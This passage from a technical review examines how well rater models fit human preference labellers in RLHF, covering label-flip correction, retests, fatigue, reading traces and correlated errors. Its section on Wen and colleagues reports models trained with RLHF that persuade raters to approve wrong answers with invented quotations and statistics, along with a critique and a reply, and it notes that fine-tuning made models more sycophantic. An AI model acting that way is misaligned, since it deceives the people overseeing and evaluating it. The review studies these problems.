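In the tests of FA-DPO, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO, the researchers created wrong labels by flipping some at random and others according to simple features, but most labels were still correct. The tests therefore show that the methods can recover a pattern that most labels support, but not what happens when most labels on a topic are wrong.

The labels and judgments in these tests also came largely from AI systems. Liu, Cai and colleagues report that GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, the dataset used for both FA-DPO and PLC-DPO. Language models and reward models then scored the results. If a judge model gave higher scores to confident prose, a method would score better for preserving the same bias in the labels.

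The answers about South Africa show how correction can make a shared mistake worse. Raters who are 80% sure that Zuma is president choose the Zuma answer 77% of the time. If 20% of their labels are then flipped by accident, 66% of the recorded labels favor that answer, and an ordinary fit estimates that the Zuma answer is better by 0.67 points. Robust DPO correctly undoes the flips and estimates 1.2 points, which is closer to what the raters meant but further from the truth.

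A method that reverses individual labels could go further and make the labels unanimous for the wrong answer. Once the policy has learned to prefer the Zuma answer, the labels that favor Ramaphosa contradict it, and the method reverses them if the contradiction is strong enough. Cho and colleagues acknowledge the related weakness that their signal can fail when the policy and its starting model share systematic errors.

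Developers can reduce this risk by checking suspected flips before reversing any labels. They can give a sample of the flagged pairs to raters who have the relevant sources. If these raters mostly agree with the policy, the flagged labels were probably slips. If they mostly agree with the flagged labels, the method would have reversed the labels of raters who knew the answer.

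## Testing rater models against real raters

Simulated raters follow whatever formula the researcher gives them, so they can't show whether the formula is right. Language models that imitate people can't yet replace real raters either. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 people two years after they had rated chatbot answers for PRISM, and had GPT-4o simulate each of them in the same experiment. GPT-4o ranked the four chatbots in roughly the right order overall, but it predicted individual judgments much less well than people's own consistency would allow, and it showed stronger position biases than the people did.

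A developer therefore has to test the model on the raters themselves. The available checks take little effort, but each tests only one or two of the model's assumptions.

### Repeat the same question

The Bradley–Terry model treats each label on a pair of outputs as an independent draw with a fixed probability. If a rater chooses one output with probability p, two labels on that pair agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% at p = 0.8.

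This happens to be the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), whose participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information. Ten participants repeated 75 judgments three days later without seeing their earlier choices. The last column of the table gives the p that would produce each rate if all pairs in the row were alike.

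| First judgment | Preferred the same answer again | Rate | Implied p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% | 85% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% | 71% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% | 80% |

If strong preferences reflect larger reward gaps, they should be more stable, and the results fit this prediction. But the 15-point difference has a standard error of at least 11 points, so it could be due to chance. The researchers still relied on it when they decided to test their reward model only on strong preferences.

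If accidental clicks alone explained the changes among strong preferences, the flip rate would be 15%, three times the rate Christiano and colleagues assumed. That seems too high for accidents. Some people may have changed their minds, and some may have moved to "about the same", which counts as a mismatch here although it isn't a reversal.

A retest can't detect a mistake that the rater makes every time. The rater who is 80% sure that Zuma is president, with a precision of β = 3, would give the same label twice 95% of the time and be wrong 97% of the time.

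Comparing each rater's consistency with the agreement between raters is more informative. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. But raters agreed only modestly with each other on overall similarity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random errors would have made people contradict themselves as well as each other, so these raters probably understood the question differently. Preferences may be harder to repeat than similarity ratings, but a developer can make the same comparison for them by sending some pairs back to the same rater and others to a new one.

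### Ask a similar question

Few existing datasets contain repeated questions, so Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for similar prompts that the same person had rated. They searched PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The two scores differed by at least 15 points, which they counted as inconsistent, in 20% of the pairs from PRISM and 36% of those from PluriHarms.

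But a careful rater may have good reason to score similar prompts differently. The 673 observations from PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four of these pairs differ enough in meaning that one prompt deserves a higher score. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 71% of the scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

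Even for the equivalent pairs, the cause of a difference in ratings is debatable. One rater gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to maximize its power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this to the wording. But someone who knows little about reactors could easily mistake the second request for an ordinary engineering question, in which case the cause would be limited knowledge.

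PRISM contains some exact repeats. One person scored the same greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 repeats, all with conflicting scores, so we can't tell from them how often people contradict themselves. PRISM participants also scored several answers to a prompt together, and a greeting may look better next to a bad answer than next to a good one.

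In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points higher for harm on average. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases ratings in one direction rather than adding symmetric noise.

A rater who scores almost everything near 100 can't be very inconsistent, so the filter may favor harsh raters over careful ones. Removing raters at random would also change some close majorities. The 18.6% therefore measures how much the classifications depend on the choice of raters, but it doesn't establish which were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

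### Watch raters read

A model with one precision for all comparisons assumes, in effect, that raters look equally closely at everything. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tested how people read by blurring the text of 1,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, so that participants had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. Three of the 300 participants judged each comparison.

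People reread something in 54% of trials, most often the answer they ended up choosing. They tended to skip the ends of answers, especially of the one they rejected. B-Pref's short-sighted rater makes the opposite mistake by giving the most weight to the end of a clip. A simulated rater for text should probably give less weight to the end of an answer.

| Behavior | Raters who agreed | Raters who disagreed |
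|---|---|---|
| Rereading | More common | Less common |
| Going back and forth between the answers | Less common | More common |
| Reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms |
| Share of words read | 58% | 57% |

The raters who disagreed read 7% slower and covered the same share of the words, which is evidence against haste as the main cause of disagreement. The results fit better with pairs that were close in quality or evidence that was faint, but reading times can't distinguish these two explanations.

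The study may understate how much raters rush in ordinary labeling, because its participants knew the software was tracking the mouse and the instructions told them to read carefully. Several also complained that the interface slowed them down. Raters who all skip the end of an answer can still agree with each other while missing a contradiction there.

The recordings also make it possible to check whether raters default to the answer on one side. The researchers randomized the answers' positions and found no preference for either side (p = 0.59).

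### Look for signs of fatigue

Most rater models also assume that precision and flip rate stay constant over a project. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, in which three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. The students' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

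Runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of 1.4–1.5 labels during training to 1.7–1.9 in the last batches, mainly because of two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labeling on autopilot.

The change is smaller than it sounds because even a careful rater labeling tweets in random order would produce runs of identical labels averaging 1.6 in length. This average is 1/(1 − Σp²), where each p is one label's share of the final dataset. Later batches that happened to contain more negative or neutral tweets would also produce longer runs. A better test compares each rater's runs with those in a shuffled copy of the same labels.

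For comparisons, a developer can randomize which option appears on the left and measure the lengths of runs of "left" and "right" choices. The average run should be about 2. A rater who keeps clicking on the left will have longer runs, but one who clicks at random will also average about 2, so this check misses the random lapses that most models assume.

Labeling speed did not help detect the decline in agreement. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but mostly while agreement was still high. The best predictor was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labeled it within a minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The researchers suggest that exams and deadlines spread out the later work and lowered its quality. But a kappa of 0.98 is remarkably high for a subjective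 task. Although the students were supposed to work independently, those who labeled the same tweets within a minute of each other may have been sitting together, and timestamps can't show whether they talked.

### Compare ratings with known answers

A developer needs tasks with known answers to measure raters' accuracy, because raters can be consistent and agree with each other but still be wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of this kind, tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot.

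On the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was correct. They saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a model's argument for one of the answers. On the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. For 250 questions per task, they judged outputs from models before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which.

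For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward model built for the task and another with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, but the raters approved more outputs.

| Task and reward | Approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved | All judgments wrong |
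|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Independent noise can't produce this pattern. If raters flip their judgments at a rate ε, they approve any wrong output with probability ε. Training changes the model's outputs but not ε, so the share of wrong outputs they approve should stay the same. But it rose by 18 to 24 points, which means the raters' mistakes depended on the output.

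Lower precision explains only part of the increase. If mistakes were subtler, raters would guess more, and their approval of wrong outputs would move towards 50%. The programming result is compatible with that. On the reading task, however, raters approved 65% and 70% of the wrong outputs, so something must have pushed them towards approval. In the rater model, this would be a default towards approval or a false belief. Raters' comments suggest both, as they found the trained model's invented quotations and statistics convincing.

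The raters were still trying. Readers used the full three minutes for both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But three minutes was far too short to read the whole passage, which would take about a quarter of an hour at 240 words per minute.

A later critique casts doubt on how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code for the reading task cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the passage. Training under these conditions can teach a model to write convincing answers but not to find the correct ones.

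When the training was repeated with the general reward model, a newer language model and full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer appeared to earn a higher reward by being less accurate. Changing only the language model and the prompting also removed that sign with the short passages, but accuracy stayed near chance. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut off.

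In a version of the critique titled *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues reply that many developers have to shorten their inputs. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real raters don't have time to check long sources either.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study. Their results undermine the claim that standard RLHF usually teaches models to mislead people, but they don't affect the evidence on how raters responded to persuasive wrong answers. That evidence is what matters for choosing a rater model.

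### Check whether raters share their errors

Majority voting and most formulas for the number of labels needed assume that raters err independently. A developer who knows the correct answers can test this assumption with two correlations. In the programming study, one rater's judgments correlated with the truth at 0.49, and two raters' judgments correlated with each other at 0.63.

1. If errors were independent once the truth is fixed, two raters would be correlated only through the truth, at 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24.
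2. The remaining correlation between their errors is (0.63 − 0.24)/(1 − 0.24), or about 0.51.
3. When errors have a correlation of c, averaging n raters reduces the error variance as much as averaging n/[1 + (n − 1)c] independent ones.

With c = 0.51, ten raters give about as much information as 1.8 independent raters, and an unlimited number give about as much as two. The raters probably shared a method. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so most of them would miss the fault in a program that failed only on unusual inputs. Ten students from similar courses may be more alike than a typical group of raters, so the limit of two shouldn't be applied to other groups without a new measurement.

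Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that working conditions could be another common cause. For example, raters under the same stress might all prefer more comforting answers. They present a plan for testing this but no data yet. They also usefully distinguish correlated errors from errors in the same direction. If stress shifts every rater's judgment in one direction, the average is biased even when the raters' errors are statistically independent.

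### Look for influences raters do not report

Raters can't always say what affects their choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said they valued with how they rated 29,347 answers. The survey asked about qualities such as factuality, safety and helpfulness, but not length.

Length nevertheless had the strongest association with the ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, controlling for the model and the answer's position, answers one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher out of 100. The corresponding differences were 3.69 points for relevance to the prompt, 1.93 for lists and headings, and −2.14 for refusals and disclaimers.

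This effect may not all be a default, because longer answers may contain more useful information, in which case length is part of the reward gap. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations also gave length less weight, which suggests that taste explains some of the effect. The study is observational, so it can't show how much of the 5.56 points comes from value and how much from bias. To separate the two, a developer could pad some answers without adding information and see whether their ratings rise.

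The distinction matters because training passes both on to the model. Kirk and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on PRISM ratings became more verbose and more sycophantic, and that people preferred these models in short conversations.

A separate default for each rater would be hard to estimate. Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much people valued length, but a typical participant had only six conversations. When the researchers estimated each feature's weight from two random halves of a person's conversations, the two estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. The most useful personal information improved prediction of choices by 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 percentage points for a better model of the whole group.

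Asking raters to explain their choices may not reveal the influence either. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between two AI answers and then justified their choice. On four trials per person, the justification page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. They missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer.

Wu concludes that raters construct preferences as they go. The experiment supports the narrower claim that an explanation is poor evidence of what caused a choice if it fits the rejected answer equally well. The page no longer showed the other answer, so people may have forgotten which unfamiliar text they had picked, and their original choice could still have been sound.

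### Attention, knowledge or disagreement

Most of these checks, like the loop test on Chatbot Arena votes, can reject a rater model without identifying why the model fails. The table shows what each cause of failure would typically produce.

| Check | Limited attention | Limited knowledge | Real disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rater, same pair | Labels change, unless a default decides | Labels change if the rater guesses, but not if they hold a false belief | Labels stay the same |
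| Different raters, same pair | Near-even split, or agreement on a shared default | Near-even split, or agreement on a shared false belief | Stable split |
| Reading behavior | Skipped text and short times | Normal or slow reading | Normal reading |
| Labels over time | Longer runs and falling agreement | Little change | Little change |
| Known answers | Errors | Errors | Not applicable if the answer is a matter of taste |
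| Effect of length | Larger when raters skim | Larger when raters can't check the content | Varies with the rater's stated wishes |

Limited attention and limited knowledge look the same in several rows of the table, so a developer still needs the earlier test that varies time and information separately. None of the studies of real raters in this section varied either one while collecting preference labels. Wen and colleagues kept their time limits fixed at three and ten minutes, and they list raters of different ability as a question for future work. Dandekar and colleagues' driving study came closer because it varied what people had seen of a car before they compared videos of it, but it had no correct answers to check their choices against.

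The programming task would be easy to adapt. Raters could choose between a correct program and a persuasive wrong one, with one group given ten minutes, another thirty, and a third ten minutes plus the results of the full set of tests. If the test results helped but the extra time did not, longer deadlines would waste money.
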